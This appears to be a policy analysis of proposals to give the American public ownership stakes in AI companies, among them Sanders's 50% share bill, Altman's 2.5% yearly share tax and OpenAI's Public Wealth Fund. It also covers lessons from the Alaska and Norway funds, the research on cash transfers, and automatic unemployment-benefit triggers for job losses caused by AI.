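Where the government's money goes also depends on who sells it the shares. If it buys new shares, the money goes to the AI company, which can spend it on data centers, but if it buys existing shares, the money goes to employees and early investors who want to cash out. Voters who think the industry already has too much money would dislike both options.

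The government could acquire shares more cheaply by asking for them when companies want its help. For example, when OpenAI asked for federal credit support in January 2025, the government could have offered to guarantee a loan in return for a stake, much as it took a stake in Intel in return for grants. The company would get something for its shares, so the stake would be neither a gift nor a confiscation. However, the size of the fund would depend on how much help the industry needed.

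### Sanders's plan to take half

*An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) argues that the public co-owns AI and that a tax would establish this better than anything else. With a tax, Congress decides how much is paid and on what terms, rather than leaving both to the donor, as a gift does.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the most ambitious proposal of this kind on June 18, 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require AI companies to issue enough new shares to give the government a 50% stake. Sanders had announced the plan in early June, and Altman asked to see him that week. *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman’s private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that they met for nearly an hour, and that Altman said he too wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but couldn't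 support 50%. Sanders wants half so that the public has a say in decisions as well as a share of the money.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his proposed AI sovereign wealth fund would be worth $7 trillion at current valuations, and says it could start by paying every American more than $1,000 a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic are together worth only about $900 billion, so most of the rest would have to come from companies that supply the computing power.

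The bill covers them through a broad definition of an AI business, which includes running AI data centers, making the chips and other electronics used in those centers, such as network switches, and building advanced robots. It also includes developing or selling any model whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations, a level that the largest models reached around 2023. A company whose sales from these activities pass $200 million a year would have to give up half its shares, while one just below that threshold would give up none.

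AI companies with other businesses would have to split in two within 90 days of the law's passage, and the government would take half of the AI company. This deals with the Alphabet problem, but the deadline is unrealistic. AT&T needed two years to break itself up in the 1980s. Google's search engine and AI models also share data centers, so the new companies would at first have to rent computers from each other.

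Under the bill, whenever a company issues more shares, to raise money or to pay employees, it has to give the government an equal number. The tax therefore continues after the initial transfer, although Sanders calls that transfer a one-time tax.

After the 50% tax, the private owners and the government each hold $50 billion of the $100 billion company in the table. The company then sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data center that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the government's half is worth $55 billion. The new investors hold the $10 billion they paid for, which leaves the original owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion even though the project broke even. To avoid a loss, they would need the data center to be worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

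The company could avoid this by borrowing the $10 billion, because the owners and the government would then share any profit or loss on the project equally. The bill would therefore push AI companies toward debt, which makes them more likely to fail in a downturn. It would hurt young companies most, because lenders look for steady income and young companies rarely have any. Congress could fix much of the problem by dropping the matching rule and letting new investors dilute the government like any other owner.

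Columbia Gorge News reports that critics expect AI companies to move abroad, and quotes a policy analyst who calls the idea "nutty". The bill partly addresses this. If a foreign company takes over an American AI company, US tax law would still treat the resulting company as American if the old shareholders own more than half of it, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stay in the United States. Companies with substantial operations in their new home country are exempt. The rule also does little to stop founders from starting their next company in London or Toronto, since they would have no American company to move.

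DeHaven objects to the comparison with Norway and Alaska, whose funds grew out of resources that their governments already owned or controlled. The bill's answer is that AI is also a "public resource" because it derives its value from humanity's books, code, art and conversations. That is a reasonable moral claim but a weak claim of ownership. If a book used for training has an owner, it is the author or publisher, and the government has no more right to compensation than any other reader. Sanders doesn't need the argument, though, because governments already tax the profits of factories they never owned.

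### Would the courts allow it?

A law that took half of a company's shares would face a challenge in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use, but it doesn't stop Congress from taxing. The outcome would depend largely on whether judges accepted that the transfer was a tax.

The closest precedent is a 2015 Supreme Court ruling about raisins. To keep prices up, the government had made growers set aside part of their crop, 47% in one year, for it to sell or give away. The Court ruled that this was a taking and that the government had to pay for it. Opponents of the Sanders bill could argue that shares should be treated the same way. Supporters could reply that nobody had called the raisin program a tax, and that a company issuing new shares gives up nothing it already has. But the shareholders would lose half the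 value of their holdings, so that reply may not persuade a judge.

Even if the transfer counts as a tax, it might be unconstitutional. The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, which makes a national tax on wealth unworkable. If one state had twice as much taxable wealth per person as another, its rate would have to be half as high. The bill calls its levy an excise, a tax on an activity, which is exempt from this rule. Opponents would answer that a levy measured by a company's whole value is a tax on property, whatever Congress calls it. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld a tax on American shareholders in foreign companies but avoided deciding whether Congress can tax wealth or unsold gains.

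Congress could lower the risk by letting companies choose whether to pay in cash or shares. A tax with a cash option looks more like an ordinary tax and less like a seizure. Hardly any company could raise enough cash to pay a 50% tax, so the option would mean little at that rate, but it would be a real choice at 2.5%.

### Who bears the losses

Sanders's office says that if AI companies fall in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no money to lose. But if the fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion, the payments it could support would also fall by half, and families who relied on them would lose income.

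People who depend on the fund would also have a reason to want the government to rescue a failing AI company. The bill bars the fund from spending its money on rescues, but Congress could still use other money. The government takes a more direct risk when it pays for shares, as it did with Intel and would if it borrowed money to buy them.

Sanders's plan is more popular with the public than in Congress. In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites, about seven in ten Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to a public fund. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

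### A yearly tax in shares

Altman proposed a compulsory plan, the "American Equity Fund", in *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021), an essay on his website. Each year, every company above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value, and owners of private land would pay it 2.5% of the land's value in dollars. The fund would distribute the money and shares to all citizens over 18.

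He assumed that American companies, then worth about $50 trillion, and private land, then worth about $30 trillion, would both roughly double in value within a decade. Assuming the new taxes would lower those values somewhat, he projected about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults. The sum is so large because the tax would apply to retailers, banks and oil companies as well as AI developers.

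At a rate of 2.5% a year, citizens who kept all the shares they received under Altman's plan would own 1 − 0.975ⁿ of each company after n years. Their part would be 5% after two years, 22% after ten and 50% after about 27. Sanders's bill would take the same 50% at once. Unlike under Sanders's bill, citizens would own the shares themselves and could sell them, perhaps to the same wealthy investors who owned them before.

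Altman preferred a tax paid in shares to a tax on profits because companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them abroad. That argument is sound, because a company that shifts $10 billion of profit to Ireland to save tax becomes more valuable, so it would owe slightly more under a tax on its market value. A tax in shares would also reach the pension funds, charities and foreign investors who generally escape capital gains tax. If every company paid with 2.5% of its shares, the government would need to value a private company only to decide whether it is large enough to pay. Under a capital gains tax, an outdated valuation could change the bill by billions.

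The weakness of Altman's plan is that the tax ignores how well a company is doing. It would cut a 7% annual return on shares to about 4.3%, taking more than a third of an ordinary investor's gain, but it would take only 3 points of a 20% return on an AI company's shares. Companies whose value is falling would pay too. The tax would therefore discourage investment in ordinary businesses without taking much of the unusual wealth Altman expected AI to create. A tax on economic rent would spare ordinary returns.

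The land tax makes more economic sense, because a tax can't reduce the amount of land, but it faces greater legal obstacles. Lawyers have long agreed that a tax on owning land is a direct tax, so without a constitutional amendment, Congress would have to divide it among the states by population.

### What Altman asked for in 2021 and what OpenAI offered in 2026

Altman's old plan would have been much more expensive for OpenAI than the gift it discussed with the Trump administration. At the March 2026 valuation, a 2.5% tax comes to $21.3 billion a year. OpenAI would hand over almost as large a share of itself in two years as it has offered to give once, and then it would keep paying. For the country the gap is wider still. Even at 2021 prices, 2.5% of all American companies would have been about $1.25 trillion a year, compared with a single gift of $91 billion if both OpenAI and Anthropic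 gave 5%. (The threshold for smaller companies would have lowered the first figure somewhat.)

The blueprint contains neither plan. It does list higher corporate income taxes among its options, although Altman argued in 2021 that they were too easy to avoid.

The retreat has practical reasons. A company can offer its own shares but can't promise anyone else's, and 5% of its shares now may be worth more to the public than a yearly tax that Congress never passes. Altman also presented the 2021 plan as a way to start a conversation, much as OpenAI describes the blueprint. But the cost to his own company has changed greatly. A share sale in 2021 valued OpenAI at about $14 billion, so the tax he proposed that year would have cost its owners about $350 million, had the company been large enough for the tax to apply.

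## How the fund would invest, who would control it and what it would pay

OpenAI writes that the Public Wealth Fund "could invest in diversified, long-term assets", which would include AI companies and other businesses that use AI. The returns could go directly to citizens, but the blueprint doesn't say how much anyone would get.

### What each person would receive

**yearly payment per person = payout rate × fund value ÷ population**

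The payout rate is the share of the fund's value paid out each year. The Sanders bill sets it at 5%, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, and Alaska withdraws the same share of its fund. Divided among 340 million Americans, a 5% payout gives these amounts:

| What the fund owns | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation | $42.6 billion | $6 |
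| 5% of OpenAI at its November 2026 valuation | $62.5 billion | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI and 5% of Anthropic, late 2026 | $137 billion | $20 |
| Half of the AI industry, as Sanders's office values it | $7 trillion | $1,030 |
| Enough to pay out the test case's $1.2 trillion a year | $24 trillion | $3,530 |

The newer OpenAI figure comes from a funding round that reportedly valued the company at $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic went public on November 19. At the December 2 closing price of $111.78 (Lee, 2026, *앤트로픽 상장 구조, 보호예수 해제 전에 읽을 숫자 5개*), its 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.5 trillion. A gift of 5% of each company would be worth 50% more than in the summer, but it would still pay each American only $20 a year.

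A $24 trillion fund would be worth almost twice as much as Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia combined, which were worth $12.5 trillion in November, based on values in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Even a fund that size would not make up for the wages that individual workers lost. If the $1.2 trillion had been the pay of 16 million workers earning $75,000 each, each of them would receive $3,530, the same as someone who still had a job.

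The $7 trillion estimate may also be too high. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies would lose value if the government took half of them with the stated aim of being able to slow them down. If investors valued the companies 30% lower, the payment would fall to about $720.

A fund can grow before it pays anyone. Alaska's fund returned 8.08% a year over the ten years to June 2025, according to APFC, the state corporation that manages it. At 8% a year, a fund slightly more than doubles in a decade. After ten years at that rate, the two 5% gifts could pay $44 per person, and the $7 trillion fund could pay $2,220, or about $1,740 in today's money if inflation averaged 2.5%. The $7 trillion fund would take 16 years to reach $24 trillion, and the two gifts would take 67 years.

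If the $7 trillion fund instead paid out 5% a year from the start, it would still grow by 3% a year, and the annual payment per person would reach $1,380 after ten years. Reinvesting everything for those ten years would make that annual payment $840 higher, but each person would first miss about $11,800 in payments. People who lost their jobs during that decade would get no help from the fund when they needed it.

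### Starting with AI shares

A fund that began with gifts from AI companies would be highly concentrated. Greg Allen, who runs the investment consultancy Callan, warned Alaskan lawmakers about this risk when they wanted to put the state's fund into the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. About a third of the index's value comes from seven technology companies. "There's no planet on which that's considered diversified", Allen told them, as reported in KMXT's *Alaska Permanent Fund’s performance compares favorably to peers, evaluators tell lawmakers* (2026). A fund holding only shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on two companies that sell similar products. Adding shares in their suppliers would not spread the risk much, since Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips, as Prospect points out.

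There is still a good argument for keeping some of the AI shares. If AI replaces many workers and its makers keep the profits, those shares will rise just when people need the money. But employers that use AI may gain more than the companies that sell it, as in the earlier example of a $100,000 job. A fund that owned both kinds of company, as OpenAI suggests, would share in both gains. It would offer little protection if competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers, or if AI shares crashed in an ordinary recession.

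To diversify, the fund would have to sell some of its AI shares, and OpenAI's are hard to sell because they don't trade on an exchange. The company has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September but lowered its target to $1.25 trillion when investors showed less interest than it expected. A government selling a large block before the listing would probably have to accept a discount.

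Anthropic's listing shows that a public market doesn't immediately solve the problem. The company sold only about 8.4% of its shares in the offering, and most other owners agreed not to sell theirs for a set period (a lock-up). MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculates that about 1.6 billion more shares become eligible for sale within 76 days, on top of the 1.13 billion in the offering, and warns that the extra supply could lower the price. A 5% stake would be another 670 million shares.

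The price is also unstable. Anthropic's shares closed at $82.79 on November 25 and at $111.78 a week later, so a 5% stake would have gone from $55 billion to $75 billion. Selling a little each day over several years would limit both problems, but the fund's returns would still depend on AI during those years.

If the fund paid out 5% a year, it would have to sell shares every year. Technology companies usually reinvest their profits instead of paying dividends, and Cameron estimates that a 5% payout is about ten times what their shares typically yield in cash. A $7 trillion fund that received 0.5% in dividends would have to sell $315 billion of shares a year to cover the rest, more than three times the $94 billion raised in Anthropic's offering, the largest ever. The market could probably absorb those sales, because much of the fund would be in companies such as Nvidia, whose shares trade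 heavily every day.

But the sales would reduce the government's share of the votes. If the fund sold 4.5% of its shares each year, a 50% stake would shrink to 48% after one year and to about 32% after ten. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to control AI companies or to pay citizens, but can't do both for long. That is right about majority control, but a shareholder with 32% of the votes would still have more influence than anyone else at most companies.

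### What Alaska and Norway do with their funds

Supporters of a national fund often cite the funds in Alaska and Norway. Both have lasted for decades, but most of what they pay out goes to their governments, and Norway's makes no payments to individuals.

| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Part of the state's oil and mineral royalties, since 1977 | The state's petroleum revenue; set up in 1990 |
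| Latest value | $91.9 billion in June 2026, about $124,000 per resident | Well over $2 trillion, more than $390,000 per citizen |
| Yearly withdrawal | 5% of the average value over five years | About 3%, averaged over time |
| Where the money goes | State budget and a yearly dividend | National budget |
| Payment per person in 2026 | $1,000, plus $200 of energy relief | None |

Alaska averages its fund's value over five years, as APFC explains, so that one bad year doesn't wreck the state budget. A national AI fund would need something similar. Suppose it was worth $7 trillion for four years and then fell to $3.5 trillion. A payment based on the latest value would drop from $1,030 to $515, but the five-year average would still be $6.3 trillion, which supports a payment of $926. However, the fund would be paying out 9% of its current value that year. If share prices didn't recover, the payment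 would fall to $515 anyway, and the fund would have shrunk further in the meantime.

A fund can sustain a 5% annual withdrawal only if its investments return an average of 5% plus inflation, as Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* notes. If a fund earned 6% while inflation was 3%, each payment would buy about 2% less than the one before, and after 20 years the fund would have lost a third of its real value. Alaska's fund has done well by this measure. APFC (2026) reported in a February review that the fund had earned $114.5 billion since 1977, and that the state had spent $51.4 billion of it and kept the rest invested.

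Alaskans directly receive only about 17 cents of each dollar the state withdraws from its fund. The withdrawal for the current budget year is about $4 billion, of which $674 million goes to dividends, according to Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026). The rest pays for public services. If Congress divided the proceeds of a $7 trillion fund in the same way, the $1,030 payment would fall to about $174.

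Alaska used a formula to set the dividend until 2016, when a severe budget shortfall led lawmakers to start choosing the amount themselves, according to Chilkat Valley News. The formula is still in state law, but the Alaska Supreme Court has ruled that the money needs the legislature's approval every year and that the governor can veto it. Under the formula, each person would have received about $3,800 in 2025, according to Fortune (2025), but the actual payment was $1,000.

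Alaska's politicians argue over the size of the dividend every spring. For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,650 per person, which would have left the state with a $1.5 billion deficit. The House voted for $1,500 and the Senate for $1,000, and negotiators settled on $1,000 plus the energy payment, which higher oil prices made affordable, the Juneau Independent reports. Since 2020, lawmakers have approved larger dividends in election years than in other years.

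Even the investment rules have become political in Alaska. The state's constitution protects the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund, so the state can spend only from a separate account that holds the earnings. Lawmakers are supposed to move some of those earnings into the principal each year to make up for inflation, but this leaves less to spend. They made no transfer for the year to June 2026, when APFC (2026) put the amount needed at $1.5 billion. In January, the legislature's finance director, Alexei Painter, estimated that fully protecting the principal would leave about a one-in-three chance of the spendable account falling short at least once in ten years. The fund then returned 12.42% for the year, which probably reduced that risk.

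The federal government would rely less on its fund than Alaska does. The withdrawal from Alaska's fund provides about 59% of the state's general revenue, whereas $350 billion from a national fund would equal only 6.5% of federal revenue. But the federal government has a deficit of nearly $2 trillion, and in a bad year Congress could easily decide to spend the money elsewhere.

Norway's fund has a stricter rule. Under it, the government is meant to spend no more than the fund's expected annual return after inflation, an estimate it lowered from 4% to 3% in 2017. The rule is a political agreement, and the government can exceed the limit in a crisis, as it did during the pandemic. At 3%, a $7 trillion American fund would pay $618 per person each year if all the money withdrawn went to citizens. Norwegians get their share as public services, which suits a country where voters broadly trust the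 government to spend the money well. An advantage of a yearly check is that people notice when politicians reduce it, although Alaska's politicians have done so anyway.

### Who would control the shares

Shares usually carry votes, so someone would have to decide how to vote the fund's shares. With a 5% gift, those votes would hardly matter. Lee notes that Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the company's votes, so they could outvote the government and all other shareholders combined.

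Under Sanders's bill, an independent commission would use the fund's votes to block decisions that harm Americans. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them. This would let the government stop a dangerous product launch without waiting for Congress to pass a law. It would also let a president with a friendly Senate choose commissioners who might press an AI company to change how its chatbot answers political questions, or to build its next data center in a swing state.

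Americans had a similar argument in the 1930s. The original Social Security Act of 1935 would have built up large reserves, and officials debated whether to invest them in private companies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported Social Security, feared that this would give Washington too much power over business. According to the Hoover Institution, a Stanford research center that generally favors free markets, some New Deal supporters shared his worry. Congress restricted the reserves to government bonds, and within four years it had largely given up on building large reserves.

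Other countries have found ways to own shares with less interference. Canada's parliament created a separate board in 1997 to invest the national pension plan's money, which now exceeds C$700 billion. The board's directors, who are selected for their expertise through an independent process, choose the managers and the investments. Politicians can't easily change these arrangements, because amending the law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces.

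The United States already has a working example in the Thrift Savings Plan, a roughly $1 trillion retirement fund for federal employees. It holds shares in thousands of companies through index funds, which buy a whole market instead of picking companies. Federal law bars the plan's board from voting those shares, so outside investment managers do it. A Public Wealth Fund could copy this, but it would give up the influence that Sanders wants and hand a few large investment firms even more votes than they have now.

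However, Congress could later repeal any safeguard written into ordinary law, and the states would have no veto like that of the Canadian provinces. Alaska's constitution has protected its fund's principal for 50 years, but the state stopped following the dividend formula, which is only a statute, when it ran short of money in 2016. This suggests that a constitutional amendment would protect a national fund better, but 38 states would have to ratify it.

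The Hoover Institution concludes that a fund's success depends more on how it is governed than on how the government pays for it. That may be true of a fund the size of Norway's, but the gifts Altman has discussed would produce a payment of about $20 however well the fund was governed.

### A regulator that profits from the companies it regulates

A government that owns AI shares earns less when it restricts AI companies. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, warns that such a government may hesitate to act against them on safety or competition. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, the technologist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier go further and argue that public ownership makes the companies more likely to influence the government. On this view, Altman's 5% offer could be a cheap way to guard against regulation.

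The temptation would grow with the size of the fund. Suppose a new safety rule delayed the release of more powerful models and lowered AI companies' value by 10%. If the fund held 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, it would pay each citizen $2 less a year. Few voters would notice, although officials might still care about a $14 billion loss. With the $7 trillion fund, each citizen would lose $103 a year, or $412 for a family of four. An AI company could then campaign against the rule by telling voters how much money they would lose.

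The government already has some conflict of interest, because corporate tax gives it 21% of the taxable profits of companies it regulates. But it collects that tax from every profitable company, whereas a fund that held shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would gain when those two did well at their rivals' expense. Prospect raises the possibility that a government with such a stake might ban competing Chinese models on national security grounds. A widely diversified fund would have less reason to favor any one company, which is another argument for selling the AI shares early.

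Norway avoids much of this conflict because its fund invests only abroad. Norwegian ministers don't regulate Nvidia or Microsoft, so they have few chances to raise the value of the fund's shares by treating those companies leniently. An American fund for AI companies would hold shares in companies that the US government regulates.

Even so, money has influenced Norway's decisions. The fund excludes some companies for ethical reasons. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while it reviewed the rules, partly out of concern that they could force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies. The state also still licenses Arctic oil and gas projects, though it would have reasons to do that without a fund.

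Keeping the fund's managers separate from the officials who regulate AI would help, but the regulators would still answer to a president and a Congress that wanted the yearly payment to rise. If lawmakers' main goal is safer AI, they can write rules that apply to every developer, including companies the fund doesn't own.

### What regular cash does to work and well-being

If the fund did pay people regularly, some of them might work less. The best evidence on a payment that everyone receives every year comes from Alaska, which Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu studied in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). To estimate what would have happened without the dividends, they combined other states whose employment had followed a similar path before the payments began in 1982, and compared Alaska with that combination through 2014.

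The share of Alaskans with a job was almost the same as in the comparison group, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points higher, an increase of about a sixth. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people chose to work less, while others found work because Alaskans spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. The second effect might be weaker in a national program if the money came from taxes that reduced spending elsewhere.

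A much larger payment had a clearer effect in a trial that OpenResearch, a nonprofit Altman helped fund, ran in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 similar people who received $50 a month. Researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so differences between the groups should come from the money.

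Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues (2024) reported the first results on work. People who received $1,000 a month were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the labor force than the comparison group, and they worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Their own income, excluding the payments, was about $1,500 a year lower, or about 12 cents less for each dollar they received. They spent more time on leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in job quality. Some participants had hoped to use the money to train or start a business, and they showed more interest in entrepreneurship, but the average effect on their work was small.

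The effects on well-being were disappointing. Sarah Miller and colleagues (2024) found that participants had less stress and less trouble affording food in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second. Physical health didn't measurably improve. Recipients did spend more on basics such as food, rent and transport, and gave more help to friends and relatives, which are real gains for people on low incomes even if a health survey wouldn't measure them.

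The trial is a poor guide to the Public Wealth Fund's effects because the sums are so different. Even the comparison group received $50 a month, or $600 a year, which is thirty times what the two 5% gifts would pay. A payment of $1,030 a year would still be less than a tenth of the trial's main payment of $1,000 a month. If the effect on work shrank in proportion, people receiving $1,030 a year would work about seven minutes less a week. Paying $1,000 a month to all 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year and, at a 5% payout, require a fund of $82 trillion.

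The participants could also usually find work if they wanted it. If AI made jobs scarce, a payment that led some people to work less might do little harm, since others could take the hours they gave up. But $1,030 would then be a much less adequate income.

Even a modest payment could change who benefits from owning assets. In 2024, American households in the top fifth by income received an average of about $10,200 in interest, dividends, rent and other property income, while those in the middle fifth received about $1,300, according to Keithley (2026) in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*. A payment of $1,030 per person would give a family of three $3,090, enough to more than triple the middle group's average. This is the strongest case for the fund as OpenAI describes it, because it would give a stake to people who own no shares. The fund would work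 better as a way to spread wealth than as a replacement for wages.

### Who would get nothing

OpenAI promises the fund's benefits to "every citizen". More than 20 million noncitizens live in the United States, and many of them work and pay taxes that could help build the fund. A permanent resident who lost a job to software would receive nothing from it. Excluding noncitizens would raise each citizen's payment from the $7 trillion fund by less than $100 a year.

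Alaska is more generous on this point, because permanent residents and refugees can qualify for its dividend. But applicants must normally have lived in the state for a full calendar year, and people in prison for a felony can't claim. *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026) implies that about one in five of the state's 740,000 residents didn't receive a payment this year.

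The payment could leave some low-income people no better off, because SNAP and other programs reduce their benefits as income rises. Alaska uses some of its dividend money to replace benefits lost this way. Congress could avoid the problem by not counting the payment as income.

Workers abroad would have no claim on the fund. The Philippines has well over a million people in call centers and back offices, many serving American companies. If those companies replaced them with American AI, the profits would raise the value of a fund that paid only Americans. OpenAI acknowledges that the conversation "must ultimately be global", but its blueprint offers these workers no money. Sharing the $7 trillion fund's yearly payout among the world's 8.2 billion people would give each person about $43.

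Foreign governments can buy shares in listed AI companies without the US government's permission. Norway's fund invests in thousands of companies, so Norwegians already share in the industry's gains. Poorer countries rarely have such large savings, even when their workers have more to lose from AI.

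## Benefits that rise automatically when AI displaces workers

A dividend for everyone would replace little of a lost salary, so people who lose their jobs to AI would depend more on the blueprint's adaptive safety net.

OpenAI wants governments to first make sure existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and SNAP, can cope with a surge in claims. Lawmakers would then choose measures of AI's harm to the job market and set a threshold for each. When a measure crossed its threshold, the government would expand unemployment benefits, pay cash aid quickly and hand out training vouchers. It would also offer **wage insurance**, which replaces part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The extra help would end when the measures fell back. OpenAI doesn't name the measures, the thresholds or the amounts.

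A rule that raises or lowers benefits in this way is an **automatic trigger**. Congress would vote on the rule once instead of passing a new law each time, as Quartz points out. That could save months. The recession began in December 2007, but Congress didn't extend unemployment benefits until the end of June 2008. In 2010 it let the extra benefits lapse for about seven weeks while unemployment was above 9%.

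### The trigger the United States already has

States run unemployment insurance and fund it with a tax on employers. Most pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, though Florida and North Carolina normally stop at 12. Since 1970, the Extended Benefits program has added at least 13 weeks when a state's unemployment is high enough. People's Policy Project's *States Should Activate Extended Benefit Triggers* (2021) lists the main thresholds, and TalkPoverty's *What are extended benefits* gives an older count of the states that had adopted the optional thresholds.

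| Trigger | Level | Comparison with earlier years | States that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured unemployment rate, 13 weeks | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the two previous years | All |
| Insured unemployment rate, 13 weeks | 6% | None | 29 and Washington, D.C. |
| Total unemployment rate, three months | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same months of either previous year | 11 |

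The total unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is out of work and looking. The insured rate is the share of workers covered by the unemployment insurance program who are receiving regular benefits. It is much lower because only about one in four unemployed people receives benefits, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. If nine in ten people in the labor force hold covered jobs, total unemployment would have to reach 18% before the insured rate reached 5%. A wave of layoffs would raise the share of unemployed people who receive benefits, since people who lose a job qualify more often than people who quit or just left school. Even if half of them received benefits, total unemployment would have to reach 9% for the insured rate to reach 5%.

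The insured rate also falls when people use up their benefits without finding work. In Arkansas, the extra weeks ended on October 17, 2020. The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), which took effect that December, listed the state's insured rate as 2.6%. Arkansas's total unemployment rate was 7.0%, nearly double the rate a year earlier, so the state would have kept the extra weeks if it had adopted the trigger based on total unemployment.

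States have a reason not to adopt that trigger, because they normally pay half the cost of the extra weeks. But the Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* found that triggers based on total unemployment reach substantially more people whose regular benefits have run out. It also found that the comparisons with earlier years strongly affect how many people get help.

### One state, month by month

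A hypothetical state has a labor force of 2 million and 1.8 million jobs covered by unemployment insurance. Unemployment has been 4% for years, and 20,000 people receive unemployment benefits. In February, the state's insurance companies and call centers begin replacing staff with AI, and half of the newly unemployed claim benefits. OpenAI gives no thresholds, so this example assumes that the state's new safety net starts when unemployment averages at least 5% over three months.

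| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Insured rate | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.1% | |
| February | 4.3% | 4.1% | 1.3% | Layoffs begin |
| March | 4.7% | 4.3% | 1.5% | |
| April | 5.2% | 4.7% | 1.8% | |
| May | 5.7% | 5.2% | 2.1% | Average passes the new 5% threshold |
| June | 6.2% | 5.7% | 2.3% | |
| July | 6.6% | 6.2% | 2.6% | |
| August | 6.9% | 6.6% | 2.7% | Average passes the existing 6.5% threshold |
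| September | 7.1% | 6.9% | 2.8% | |
| October | 7.2% | 7.1% | 2.9% | |

The government publishes each month's figures the following month, so the new safety net could start paying in July, and the existing trigger based on total unemployment would add weeks of benefits from about October. The trigger that applies in every state would not add any, because the insured unemployment rate never gets close to 5%.

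A claims handler who lost their job at the start of February would run out of regular benefits at the start of August. Under the new threshold, the extra weeks of benefits would already be available. Under the existing optional threshold, the handler would wait about two months for the next check. In a state that had adopted neither option, the checks would stop for good.

If the jobs never come back and unemployment stays at 7.2%, the existing optional trigger switches off in August of the third year. By then, unemployment will have been high in both of the earlier years used for comparison, and 7.2% is less than 110% of either year's rate. The same thing threatened to happen across the country in 2010, so Congress let states compare with a third, earlier year. The comparison makes sense for recessions because they end, but it would cut off benefits in the lasting slump that worries OpenAI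 most. Dropping the comparison would keep the "temporary" benefits going, but they may then become permanent.

The unemployment rate can also fall because people stop looking for work. If 50,000 of the state's 144,000 unemployed people did so, the official rate would drop from 7.2% to 4.8% and the new safety net would soon end, although nobody had found a job. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* has a good solution, which is to reduce benefits only if the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job is also rising.

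A hard cutoff causes problems even when the figures are sound. A 1992 law shortened federal benefits if national unemployment averaged less than 7% over two months. The rate was 6.9% in May 1993 and 7.0% in June, so people who ran out of state benefits after that got fewer extra weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dip in Jobless Rate Leads to Cuts in Extended Benefits*. A tenth of a point is within the survey's margin of error, and state figures are less precise than national ones. Reducing benefits in small steps would limit the effect of such errors.

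### Which job losses count

The invented state's trigger uses total unemployment, but OpenAI's summary of the blueprint refers to "AI-driven disruption", which no official statistic measures. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* notes that the occupations most exposed to AI may also differ in how much they overhired during the pandemic, how easily the work can be done from home, how much they depend on immigrants, and how much tariffs hurt them. Any of these differences could explain a fall in employment.

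Congress is trying to improve the data. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills between March 2025 and March 2026, most of them about measuring AI's effects or training workers, but questions whether anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. New York's layoff notices showed that asking employers doesn't settle the question. A tax on AI layoffs would encourage companies to deny that AI was the cause, while larger public benefits for the affected workers would give companies a reason to blame AI for ordinary cuts.

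Will Raderman of the Searchlight Institute and Alex Mechanick of the Niskanen Center, two Washington think tanks, argue that Congress should expand unemployment and reemployment programs for everyone who loses a job, according to the Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'*. The article welcomes the blueprint's safety net but objects to its reference to "industry-specific displacement" because the phrase could lead to narrow eligibility rules.

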